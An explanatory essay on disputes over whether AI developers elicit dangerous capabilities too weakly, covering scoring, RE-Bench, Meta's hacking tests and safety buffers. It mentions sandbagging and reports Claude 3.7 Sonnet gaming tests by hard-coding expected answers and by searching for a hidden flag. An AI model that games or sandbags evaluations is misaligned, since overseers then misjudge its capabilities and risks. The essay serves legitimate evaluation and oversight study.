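# How AI developers answer the charge that they test dangerous capabilities too weakly

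## What are developers accused of, and what do they say in reply?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies that build the most capable models run these tests around the time they release a model. They report the results in a safety report published with the model, called a system card or model card. In the 2025 version of its safety policy, Anthropic aimed to match its safeguards to the nature and extent of a model's risks, so a model that tests as harmless gets lighter protection.

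Outside critics say the companies test dangerous capabilities too weakly. They argue that a skilled attacker could get far more out of the same models than the companies' testers did, so a low score proves little. The companies have replied in several ways, though seldom to the critics directly. Sometimes they defend the test, and sometimes only the decision to release the model.

### From a threat to a verdict

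*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper about the assumptions behind AI testing, describes the usual procedure in five steps. Evaluators work out how a future system could cause harm. They pick precursor capabilities, which a model would show before it had the dangerous one, and design proxy tasks to test for them. They then try to get the model to do the tasks. If it ever succeeds, the developer stops work or delays the release until precautions are in place. The procedure depends on there being enough time and computing power between the precursor and the full ability for evaluators to detect the precursor first.

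In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) consider the risk that a model lets a technically minded person with no security expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators cannot test the model on a real power station, so they give it capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. They also need to know how people do on the same challenges. If a cybersecurity apprentice typically reaches a certain score, that score can serve as the threshold, and a model that scores below it presumably cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level.

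A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A rule-out verdict is the developer's conclusion that a model falls below that threshold. Policies tend to describe thresholds in words. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. No test measures this directly, so someone has to decide which score on which task represents the threshold.

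A rule-out verdict is an inability argument, a claim that the model could not do the harm even with every safeguard off. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers at the time relied mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems would not cause a catastrophe.

### What elicitation consists of

A model's score depends on how testers use the model. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test.

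The method that takes the least effort is prompting, in which testers vary the wording of the task, add worked examples, or tell the model to reason step by step before it answers. They can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and scaffolding, which is software that lets it use those tools, keep a memory and take repeated steps to work through a long task.

Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Evaluators write pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% chance on each try therefore has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Which of these figures describes the danger is disputed, and depends partly on whether an attacker could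 tell the successful attempt from the failed ones.

Developers train their public models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a model that refuses a test question scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly. A tester who wants to measure ability has to remove the refusals or get around them, because an attacker may find a way past them or steal the model.

The most laborious part is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the kind of task in the test. In what OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, its own testers train a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. People disagree about whether fine-tuning is optional. One commenter under *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an earlier forum post that compared the companies' testing practices, called it a standard technique and said he would suspect that anyone who left it out did not want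 to see the model's full abilities. He granted that ordinary performance reports have a reason to omit it, because they describe what a normal user will experience.

Goemans and colleagues say the amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Testing for threats from unsophisticated people may need only modest elicitation, while testing for threats from sophisticated groups calls for the best methods available. Under that higher standard, testers repeatedly revise prompts, scaffolding and training on a separate set of practice tasks until they see no more spurious failures (those caused by, say, a formatting slip or a missing tool rather than a lack of ability) and further effort brings little improvement. Even this may miss some capability. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state might own a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train on, which the developer's testers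 have no way to match.

Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less from a model than a capable user or attacker could. The companies are accused of the ordinary sort, in which testers do not try hard enough. Goemans and colleagues distinguish this from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They judged sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024.

### The inference behind the verdict

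The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability that a test measured and the ability that better elicitation would show. With that term in hand, the reasoning behind a rule-out verdict comes down to one inequality:

measured ability + elicitation gap < capability threshold

Suppose a developer decides that a score of 60% on a set of hacking challenges would mean a model is dangerous, and its testers get 20%. The conclusion that the model isn't dangerous still holds if better elicitation would add less than 40 points. If the testers had got 50%, an extra 10 points would be enough to overturn it.

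Readers of a system card can usually see the measured ability, but they can see the threshold only if the developer has translated its policy into a score. The gap between the measured ability and what the model can actually do is harder to establish. If outsiders get a higher score from the same model on the same tasks, they prove that the gap was at least the difference between the two scores, but nobody can prove that it is no larger, because someone may later find a better method. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify releasing advanced systems, makes this point about improvements that arrive after release. New scaffolding could make a model dangerous even if it was not dangerous when tested, so the paper requires a large margin of safety before an inability argument counts as conservative.

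A safety buffer is the margin developers leave between the score that triggers action and the capability threshold. An alert threshold is a line set below the capability threshold to give early warning; Anthropic has called it a "yellow line". Some companies space their tests by effective compute, a measure of progress that expresses better algorithms and data as an equivalent amount of extra training computation. Their buffer has to cover whatever a model may gain before the next round of tests.

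The inequality depends on the assumption that the proxy tasks track the real danger. A model could fail every capture-the-flag challenge and still help a criminal in some way that the challenges do not resemble, and no amount of elicitation on those challenges would reveal that.

### The charge of June 2025

The broadest statement of the criticism comes from Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviews the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published on their spring 2025 models. He posted it on 9 June 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate. The post makes two complaints that are easy to confuse.

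One accusation is that companies do not explain how their test results support their conclusions. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and so still below its threshold. Yet its model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and did well enough on the fourth for OpenAI to remark that the test was nearing saturation. Stein-Perlman found no explanation of why scores like these indicated safety. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro of dangerous chemical and biological ability and shared results from six multiple-choice tests, but it gave no human scores for comparison and did not say what result would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 while conceding that the stronger Opus 4 might be dangerous. It noted several times that Sonnet was less capable than Opus, but a less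 capable model can still be above the danger threshold.

Stein-Perlman found the same fault in the hacking tests. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges, but OpenAI did not say what score would have worried it. Google DeepMind had not published a threshold either, but Stein-Perlman thought its scores were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right.

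His other complaint is that companies mostly hide their elicitation from outsiders, and that the elicitation outsiders can see is poor. He writes that companies sometimes withhold tools a real user would have, or record a failure when the model stopped too early or put its answer in the wrong format. He points out that METR, an independent testing organisation, got a much higher score on a set of AI research tasks from an older Anthropic model than Anthropic got from a newer one. He adds that companies usually allow only one attempt at such tasks. In his most extreme example, other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

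The first complaint is about the threshold in the inequality, and the second is about the gap. A company could elicit a model's capabilities very well and still not explain what its scores mean, or it could publish an exact threshold and then measure the model badly. Most of what companies have said in their defence concerns elicitation, so it doesn't answer the complaint that they leave their conclusions unexplained.

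Stein-Perlman adds that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta reached the right conclusion with a worthless argument. Stein-Perlman's general charge is that developers give bad arguments, and he does not claim to have proved the models dangerous.

Stein-Perlman has stronger evidence that the companies disclose little than that their elicitation is poor across the board. The first claim has independent support. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen as among the most detailed available, with a published standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It found that all of them were weak on listing elicitation conditions in detail. The second claim is harder to establish because the companies disclose so little. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked and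 says that public information does not allow a systematic analysis, yet he concludes that reported abilities are "substantially—sometimes massively" weaker than the true ones. His examples show that large gaps have occurred, but not how large the typical gap is.

He says that explaining results, and saying what would change the company's mind, "should be easy", but concedes that better elicitation and firm accountability, which he also wants, are "more costly". A company can therefore cite expense only in reply to the complaint about elicitation, if at all, because writing down a threshold costs very little.

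### Five replies

Almost everything that developers have said in answer to such criticism fits one of five positions. Each takes a different stand on the inequality.

| Reply | Its bearing on the inequality | What must be true for it to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is small | The method was sound, so better elicitation would add little | The testers' methods were about as strong as a plausible attacker's, or the higher scores that outsiders got have no bearing on the threat |
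| The margin is wide | Better elicitation would add something, but not enough to reach the threshold | The developer can place the threshold on the scale of the test and can put a ceiling on the gap |
| Closing the gap costs too much | None: the size of the gap stays unknown | The expense was out of proportion to the danger |
| Stronger tests exist but stay unpublished | The gap is small, on evidence that outsiders cannot see | The tests took place and were strong, and readers have grounds to believe it |
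| Safeguards apply anyway | The developer no longer needs the inequality to hold | The safeguards work, and they cover the uses that the verdict would have governed |

Unlike the other replies, the argument that better testing is too expensive gives no information about the model. It may excuse the testers, but it can't support a verdict on its own. It is more reasonable when the safety margin is wide. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts that full-quality tests may be a waste of money on a model that is nowhere near dangerous, provided that the developer keeps a large enough buffer. It also warns that the step from decent to excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict, which makes it difficult to judge how large the buffer should be.

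Companies combine these replies, and one can undermine another. In a correction later added under *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, the same author reports that Anthropic said some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting (telling the model to reason in writing before it answers), but believed the gap was small. Both statements can be true, but a developer that skipped the basic techniques has not measured what they would have added, so it has to base its estimate of the gap on something else.

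The fifth reply, which became prominent during 2025, is to make a precautionary designation, which means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the developer cannot show that it has not. The developer thereby concedes the criticism that its test was too weak to rule this out, and the argument moves to whether the safeguards hold. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote in *ai companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities.

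### Where the replies appear, and what they are worth

A company publishes a system card under its own name, about a particular model, so a statement in the card about how the testers worked is the company's position on that model. The card is limited as a reply because the company writes it before outsiders have seen the tests, and so can respond only to criticism of earlier models.

Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, each covering all its public models. Under the July 2026 policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer give each report final approval, so the reports are probably the most authoritative statement of what the company believes. Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists, so critics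 can at least see that something is missing.

Safety policies bind a company more broadly but give less detail about any one test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and note that new laws increasingly build the frameworks into reporting requirements, which gives their wording more force than a voluntary promise would have. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so a defence that quotes it needs to give the date of the version. In the latest version, Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in much detail, in advance, which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This bears on the complaint about unexplained conclusions and concedes a large part of what Stein-Perlman alleged, but it is a general remark about the state of the field, and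 Anthropic does not present it as an answer to him.

Press statements also commit a company, but a sentence or two given to a journalist rarely covers how many attempts a model got or what tools it had. The best source for such details is often an employee on a forum. Anthropic staff have argued with critics on LessWrong and disclosed their jobs while doing so. Such comments can be franker than anything in a system card, and they come closest to a real exchange. They are also the easiest for a company to disown, since the employee has no authority to settle its position. A critic's report of what a company told him or wrote elsewhere, like the correction about Anthropic's missing techniques, is even less reliable. It shows what the critic understood, but nobody can hold the company to it without the original statement.

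No company is known to have replied directly to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which Stein-Perlman posted in June 2025. More than a year later, the LessWrong thread still had only 13 comments. Five are by Stein-Perlman himself, and none of the other commenters says they work at a company he criticised. The copy he put on the Effective Altruism Forum drew two comments, one of which was an automatic summary. A web search found no company response elsewhere, although it could have missed a statement to the press.

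The closest thing to a defence came from a commenter, Noosphere89, who argued that current tests provide almost no evidence of real ability, since they don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, and that Anthropic's thresholds were therefore "reasonably defensible". This argument would justify the high thresholds, but it concedes that the tests are weak. Another commenter, sanxiyn, sided with the critics, citing his own experience. He wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities, that he and others were disclosing some, and that testers who could not get it to find any lacked skill.

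## Are low scores a fault of elicitation or a defensible choice of method?

When outsiders get a higher score from a model than its developer did, the developer can reply that the two scores measure different things. Anthropic made this argument in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a few months before Stein-Perlman's post of June 2025. The company was commenting on a test result and named no critic.

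The test was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks created by METR. Developers run such tests because a model that speeds up AI research could make other risks harder to track and control. In the card, Anthropic placed the danger at the point where a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or otherwise speed up progress dramatically. Each RE-Bench task gives the model a machine-learning problem and a reference solution to improve on. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the reference solution, and a score of 1 means it matched an expert's solution.

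### The RE-Bench dispute

Anthropic ran modified versions of four of the tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24, which Anthropic called well below human performance. The card's text gives no score for the earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and describes the improvement only as very mild and within the noise. Stein-Perlman puts the earlier model's score at 0.21 and reports that METR had already got 0.51 from it on the same four tasks. If his figures are right, the earlier model scored 0.30 higher in METR's tests than in Anthropic's, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it by only 0.03.

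Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences", which it aimed to reduce in a future release. It did not describe the differences, estimate their effect, or give METR's scores. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was simply worse. He had been less sure in an earlier version of the complaint, where he conceded that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it.

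The way METR reports results could make a large difference to a model's score. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how METR splits a time budget into several short runs and keeps the best one. For a one-hour result, METR ran DeepSeek-V3 twice on each task, for 30 minutes each time, and took the higher score. For a two-hour result it used the best of four runs, and for a four-hour result the best of eight. It used different numbers of runs and different scaffolds for other models.

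Anthropic reported an average, which can be far below a best-of-several score for the same runs. For example, if a model scores 0 on half of its runs and 0.5 on the other half, its average is 0.25. The better of two runs averages about 0.38, and the best of eight averages almost 0.5. So a gap like the one between 0.21 and 0.51 could in principle come entirely from the scoring method, with no difference in elicitation. This would require scores to vary a lot from run to run, and Stein-Perlman himself noted that they did.

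However, Anthropic attributed the difference to infrastructure, not scoring. This is also plausible, since RE-Bench rewards efficient use of computing power and a different hardware setup might well change the results. But this explanation does little to support the claim that the model is safe. If Anthropic's machines limited the model's performance, then 0.24 understates what the model could do on better ones, and an attacker would not be limited to Anthropic's test equipment. Goemans and colleagues would count this as a spurious failure, which testers are supposed to remove.

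Both organisations also excluded some runs. Anthropic's chart for RE-Bench covers only trials that did not fail. Excluding failed trials would tend to raise the scores, so it can't explain why they were low. METR excluded runs that ended in server errors and admits that this might inflate its results, because a careless agent can itself crash a server.

The choice of score changes how close the model looks to a human. METR recruited 61 people with professional machine-learning experience, and they averaged 0.64 on RE-Bench after eight hours, well short of 1. A model that scores 0.51 is not far behind that average, while one that scores 0.24 is. The comparison is rough because the human average is not specific to Anthropic's four tasks.

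RE-Bench was one of four tests behind Anthropic's verdict on AI research, and Anthropic set no threshold for it. Anthropic relied more on a set of 42 software problems, of which the model solved 23% on average against a threshold of 50%. In another test, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. It succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, which Anthropic acknowledged was close to the threshold of six. The verdict could therefore hold without RE-Bench, provided that elicitation was better on the other tests. Anthropic says that it refined its prompts by studying failures, gave the model tools, and tried techniques such as external memory. This is more than minimal effort, but readers can't tell how much it helped.

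Anthropic could also point to a comparison between its own models. It tested both Sonnets in the same setup, found little difference, and concluded that the new one had crossed no threshold that the old one hadn't. This comparison is useful because any flaws in the setup applied to both models, but a weak setup can still hide a real improvement if it lowers one model's scores more than the other's. METR ran into this problem on a broader set of tasks, where its basic scaffold worked for most leading models but was not enough for DeepSeek-V3. The model did much better with a scaffold called Triframe, in which it writes a plan, proposes six commands, rates each of them twice, and carries out the highest-rated one. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that the performance of DeepSeek's next model on practice tasks also rose noticeably after less than a week of work on elicitation.

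Anthropic's later system cards did not settle the dispute. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shows that Anthropic kept the software problems and the duplicate-removal test, added a second suite of its own research tasks and a survey on how the models were used inside the company, and dropped RE-Bench. RE-Bench does not reappear in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* or the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Dropping the test may have been sensible, but it means Anthropic never showed that it had reduced the differences. Outsiders also lost a way to check the company's elicitation, because they can't run tasks that exist only inside Anthropic.

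### One attempt or ten?

Much of the disagreement over scoring is about how many attempts a model should get. Under pass@1 the model gets one try at each task, while under pass@10 it gets ten, which turns a 10% chance of success on each try into about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts on tests of this kind. In the passage that Stein-Perlman quotes, the company reasoned that if a model passes a task 10% of the time, someone can probably improve it easily until it passes far more often. On this reasoning, an occasional success is a sign that the model already has the ability and that slightly better elicitation would make it dependable. The argument therefore doesn't depend on an attacker making ten attempts.

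By the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic was scoring single attempts on its 42 software problems, each of which it expected to take an engineer more than an hour. It ran the model 20 times and reported the average, 9.65 problems. That average doesn't show pass@10, the share of problems the model would solve at least once in ten attempts. If the model solved the same ten or so problems every time and never solved the others, pass@10 would be about 23%. If it had a 23% chance on every problem, pass@10 would be about 93%. The true figure must lie between the two, and Anthropic could work it out from its own runs. Since the 50% threshold falls inside that range, the number of attempts allowed might have decided whether the model reached it. A developer that allowed ten attempts could reasonably set a higher threshold, but it would need to explain how it chose that threshold.

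The duplicate-removal test is a clearer case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 13% of trials, above the 10% that had once worried Anthropic. A model with a 13% success rate has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials. By the company's earlier reasoning, the model probably had the ability, but it did not under the card's rule, which required success in 20% of trials.

There is a good case for counting single attempts, because Anthropic's concern was a model that could *reliably* do most of the tasks that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. A model that fails nine times out of ten can't replace an employee if someone has to find the one good answer. Errors also build up over a long project. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step job without a mistake only about 35% of the time. METR raises a related worry about its own figures.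 It estimated that DeepSeek-R1 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts 35 minutes, but at 80% reliability, no model it had tested could handle tasks longer than 20 minutes. If AI research demands that sort of reliability, the 50% figure may overstate what models can do.

Anthropic has not published this argument as a reply to Stein-Perlman. He wrote that a reasonable person at the company disagreed with him about single attempts, but that he could not yet explain that person's view well.

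The case for scoring a single attempt is weaker when the user can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, as in many research tasks. A programmer can run a test suite on ten proposed fixes and keep the one that works, or time ten versions of a program and keep the fastest. For such tasks, pass@10 or METR's best-of-several scoring is closer to what a real user would get.

Anthropic already reasoned this way about hacking in the same card, where it gave the model up to 30 attempts at most of its hacking challenges. It explained that attackers can test attacks on web applications locally and lose little by failing, so even a moderate success rate could be useful to them. For attacks across several networked machines, it noted that a success after many attempts might not directly help novices, who need the model to manage by itself, but could still help experts. A defence of method ought to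 tie the number of attempts to a particular attacker, as Anthropic did here, but it offered nothing comparable for its RE-Bench score.

According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind published a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a simple pass rate and every task had the same chance of success, eight attempts would be enough to produce that increase.

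The episode shows, as Stein-Perlman argues, how much reporting choices matter. But it also helps Anthropic, because a change in scoring multiplied Google DeepMind's result almost five times, whereas METR's score for the earlier Sonnet was only about two and a half times Anthropic's. Scoring could therefore account for the whole RE-Bench gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove that Anthropic's testers were careless. Because scoring matters this much, readers learn very little about the danger from a score of 0.15 or 0.24 in a system card unless they know how many attempts the model got.

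### Meta's hacking tests

The dispute over Meta's tests is more about what the models were allowed to do than about how they were scored. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Meta tested how well language models could find and exploit flaws in software. The scores were low, and Meta concluded that models had "a ways to go" on the benchmark and were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their present state. Outside researchers raised one of these scores from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says they did it by letting the model reason in writing and use tools.

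Stein-Perlman reports that Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* listed the lack of written reasoning and tools as a limitation, but used the same method again. He does not present this disclosure as a direct answer to the people who got the higher score.

Meta's choice to test without tools makes sense for some purposes, such as comparing models on the same test, and the results are cheap to reproduce. But Meta used its earlier results to say what models could do to real computer systems, where attackers have tools. Meta also let anyone download its Llama models, so it couldn't stop users from adding tools later. Warning readers that the test omits tools is honest, but it doesn't justify the conclusion. If leaving out tools can lower a score from 100% to 5%, a low score without them can't show that a model is harmless.

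The jump to 100% comes from one test, and Stein-Perlman chose the example because it was extreme. The result doesn't show that tools would raise scores that much on other hacking tests, or that any model could break into a well-defended system. Still, the researchers used basic, widely available techniques, so Meta could not have dismissed the result by saying that only an exceptional attacker would get it.

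### When "not comparable" is a good answer

To test whether two scores are comparable, a developer can match the conditions one at a time. Anthropic could have started by rescoring its existing runs with METR's method. This would have taken almost no work, though the estimate would have been rough, since Stein-Perlman says Anthropic ran one of the tasks only four times. If the earlier Sonnet's score had risen from 0.21 to around 0.5, most of the gap would have come from scoring, and the charge of poor elicitation would have failed on this test. If the score had stayed near 0.21, Anthropic could have tried METR's scaffold on its own machines and the original tasks instead of its modified ones. Any remaining gap would have pointed to the infrastructure.

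A rerun may also show that the outsider's score is too high. Models sometimes cheat on tests, for example by calling a function that the rules forbid or by storing an answer so that a program only appears to run fast. METR checked some of its RE-Bench runs by hand for cheating and found none by DeepSeek-V3. In one of its own tests, Anthropic caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the expected answers into a program after the model's real changes had broken part of it. In a hacking challenge, the model searched the file system for the hidden text and never used the weakness it was supposed to exploit. A developer would be right to reject an outsider's high score if it came from cheating like this, but Anthropic did not say that METR's did.

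METR's score is also a poor guide to the most a model can do. METR allowed DeepSeek-V3 up to 2 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on each of its general tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 up to 8 million. It is openly unsure how much more elicitation could achieve. In the DeepSeek-V3 report, METR speculates that much more effort, including fine-tuning, would not change its results significantly, but also that some basic extra training could significantly improve the model's ability to act on its own.

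This uncertainty doesn't help a developer whose score is lower. A valid 0.51 proves that the model could reach 0.51 under METR's conditions, even if METR's other choices were imperfect. To defend its lower score, the developer has to argue that nobody who wanted to misuse the model would have those conditions.

This argument requires the developer to describe the attacker. The developer might say that its threshold concerns novices who can't recognise a correct answer and so would gain little from several attempts, or that the outsider spent more on computing than the attacker could afford. Critics could examine and dispute either claim. Anthropic's remark about infrastructure gives them no such claim to examine. It establishes that nobody should call the difference between 0.21 and 0.51 an elicitation gap, but it leaves open whether Anthropic's own score was a sound basis for a verdict.

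### What has changed since

RE-Bench is now of little use for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page of pass-or-fail results from METR's public logs, reports an average of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6 across seven tasks. These figures count passes, so they can't be compared with the scores from 2025. But when a model passes almost every time, better elicitation can barely raise its score, and the developer needs another reason to think the model is safe.

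To judge how well its models can do AI research, Anthropic now relies partly on what its staff say about using them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the staff survey behind the company's February 2026 report provides little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objects to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and cites its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It concludes that the report does not adequately support Anthropic's position on this risk. Anthropic could not answer that criticism by defending the number of attempts it gave the model or the machines it ran the model on.

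## Can a safety margin make up for weak elicitation?

A developer can also concede that its testers missed some of a model's ability, but argue that this made no difference because the model was far from dangerous. An Anthropic employee gave Stein-Perlman this answer in October 2024. It is the clearest direct reply to a critic on record from anyone at the company.

### The exchange of October 2024

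When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy for the first time, effective 15 October 2024, it also commented on how it had carried out the original. In passages that Stein-Perlman quotes, it acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer). It still believed that "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low".

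"I don't believe this," Stein-Perlman wrote in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post from the same day. He thought the claim conflicted with the missing techniques and with Anthropic's last published evaluation report, on Claude 3 Opus, in which the company said it expected it had "substantially under-elicited" the model. But he also thought better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed any model over a threshold in Anthropic's latest round of tests.

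The reply came from a commenter who said he worked on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and had helped to revise the policy. He conceded "significant under-elicitation" but thought the models had been so far below the thresholds that they probably wouldn't have reached them even with better elicitation. Another participant in the thread calls him Evan, so he was almost certainly Evan Hubinger, who heads that team. Hubinger states on his LessWrong profile that his posts and comments are his own and do not represent Anthropic's positions.

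Hubinger offered this as a clarification, but it changes the company's claim. Anthropic had said that its testers probably hadn't missed much. Hubinger said that they had missed a significant amount and that the margin was wide enough to make up for it. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's statement would have had the wrong idea about the quality of the tests, though not necessarily about the safety of the models.

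Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says that the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote up its thoughts on possible under-elicitation to accompany the Claude 3 Opus report. Anthropic shared them with its board and summarised them for the US Department of Commerce.

So the critic and the employee agreed that the elicitation was poor and that the models were probably below the thresholds anyway. They disagreed only with the company's description of its own testing. Their agreement is some evidence for the verdict, because Stein-Perlman had no reason to flatter Anthropic. However, neither of them said how far the models were from the thresholds or how much ability the testers had missed, so readers could not check whether the margin was larger than the missed ability.

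### What the testers missed in Claude 3 Opus

In its May 2024 report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic gave several reasons to think the model's scores were too low. The testers had removed refusals from the existing model instead of training a "helpful only" model from scratch, which may have damaged the model's abilities or made them harder to draw out. Anthropic also described its prompting and scaffolding as "likely far from optimal", especially in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It thought that outsiders might get substantially better performance from the model, and that fine-tuning for particular tasks could produce a large improvement.

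The company's teams then estimated how likely the model would be to cross Anthropic's warning lines if they spent three more months on elicitation and did no more pretraining (the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text). They put the chance at about 30% for the line on autonomous action, 30% for at least one of the lines on weapons, and 5% for hacking.

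If the three outcomes were independent, these figures would imply about a 53% chance of passing at least one line. The chance could be as low as 30% if the same improvement would carry the model over several lines at once, or as high as 65% if each improvement helped in only one area. Anthropic's own staff therefore thought it quite possible that a few months of better elicitation would carry the model over at least one line.

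An employee who contributed to the forecasts later warned readers not to put too much confidence in the 30%. He was predicting how the model would do against whatever thresholds Anthropic set for its next round of tests, while others may have had the existing thresholds in mind. The report refers to the current thresholds, so the teams may not all have answered the same question.

A model with a 30% chance of passing a warning line can still have a low chance of being dangerous. How low depends on how far below the dangerous level of capability Anthropic had set the line.

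### Yellow lines, red lines and alert thresholds

In 2024 Anthropic used "red line" for a capability that would make a model too dangerous to store or release under the company's existing safeguards. A "yellow line" was an easier test that a model would pass before it reached the red line. A model that failed the yellow-line test should also fail the full red-line test, so the developer could run the cheaper test first and stop if the model failed.

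An employee gave an example from the tests of whether a model could survive and copy itself on the internet. In the full version, the model might have to register a misspelt domain name, perhaps one resembling Anthropic's. The supply of good misspellings is limited, so the testers could leave that step out. A model that completed every other step would pass the yellow line, even if it might have failed at the omitted one.

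This works only if the yellow line is lower than the red one, and participants in the October 2024 thread doubted that it was. In the Claude 3 Opus report, Anthropic set its yellow line for autonomy at a 50% success rate on five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. The model got ten attempts at each task and needed one success to pass it. But in the original policy, a 50% success rate on tasks like these was part of the definition of a dangerous model.

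Stein-Perlman at first accused Anthropic of relabelling a threshold as a warning. He withdrew the charge after another commenter argued that the policy referred to a wide range of possible tasks and that the five tasks were only examples. That commenter still thought it looked like a bad yellow line. If the five tasks were a fair sample of the range, the line was no lower than the threshold it was meant to protect.

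A small sample makes this worse. Suppose a model can do 60% of all tasks of this kind, which would put it over the threshold. If it were tested on five tasks drawn at random, it would have about a 32% chance of solving two or fewer and so appearing safe. Allowing ten attempts makes the test more cautious, but it is hard to say whether that makes up for the other weaknesses.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have the same purpose. At the time of Stein-Perlman's review, the company had not published its thresholds for hacking. Unpublished thresholds may still prompt the company's staff to act in time, but they don't help outsiders judge how wide the margin is.

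### The buffer of 2023

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute, meaning that its tests should give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The company would test again after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

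Anthropic made the 6x buffer larger than the 4x testing interval so that training could continue safely while the tests took place. A model could grow by just under 4x between tests, which left a further 1.5x (6 ÷ 4) for growth during them. Anthropic didn't set any of the 6x aside for weak elicitation.

Anthropic dealt with elicitation separately. It counted a model as dangerous if the model could do the harm immediately or after fine-tuning, scaffolding and other improvements that cost less than 1% as much as its training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be less than $1 million. Anthropic also said it was important to test with close to its best elicitation techniques, because anyone who stole the model could use them too.

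The 2023 policy required both good elicitation and a safety margin. In Hubinger's reply, the margin has to cover both future growth in capabilities and whatever the testers missed. A very wide margin could still be enough, but this differs from what Anthropic had promised.

Anthropic expected the buffer to reduce the consequences of a mistake. If it found that a released model could pass the tests with better elicitation, the company would stop offering the model to new customers and review how existing customers used it. It thought that, because of the buffer, it would usually not have to withdraw the model altogether.

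If a model passed a warning line during training, Anthropic could continue once it had the stronger safeguards in place. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If the investigation found that the test had been too cautious and the model wasn't close to dangerous, Anthropic could write new tests after updating the policy. Passing a warning line could therefore lead Anthropic to raise the line instead of strengthening its safeguards. This is reasonable if the old test was too cautious, but Anthropic decides whether it was, and it also wants to continue training.

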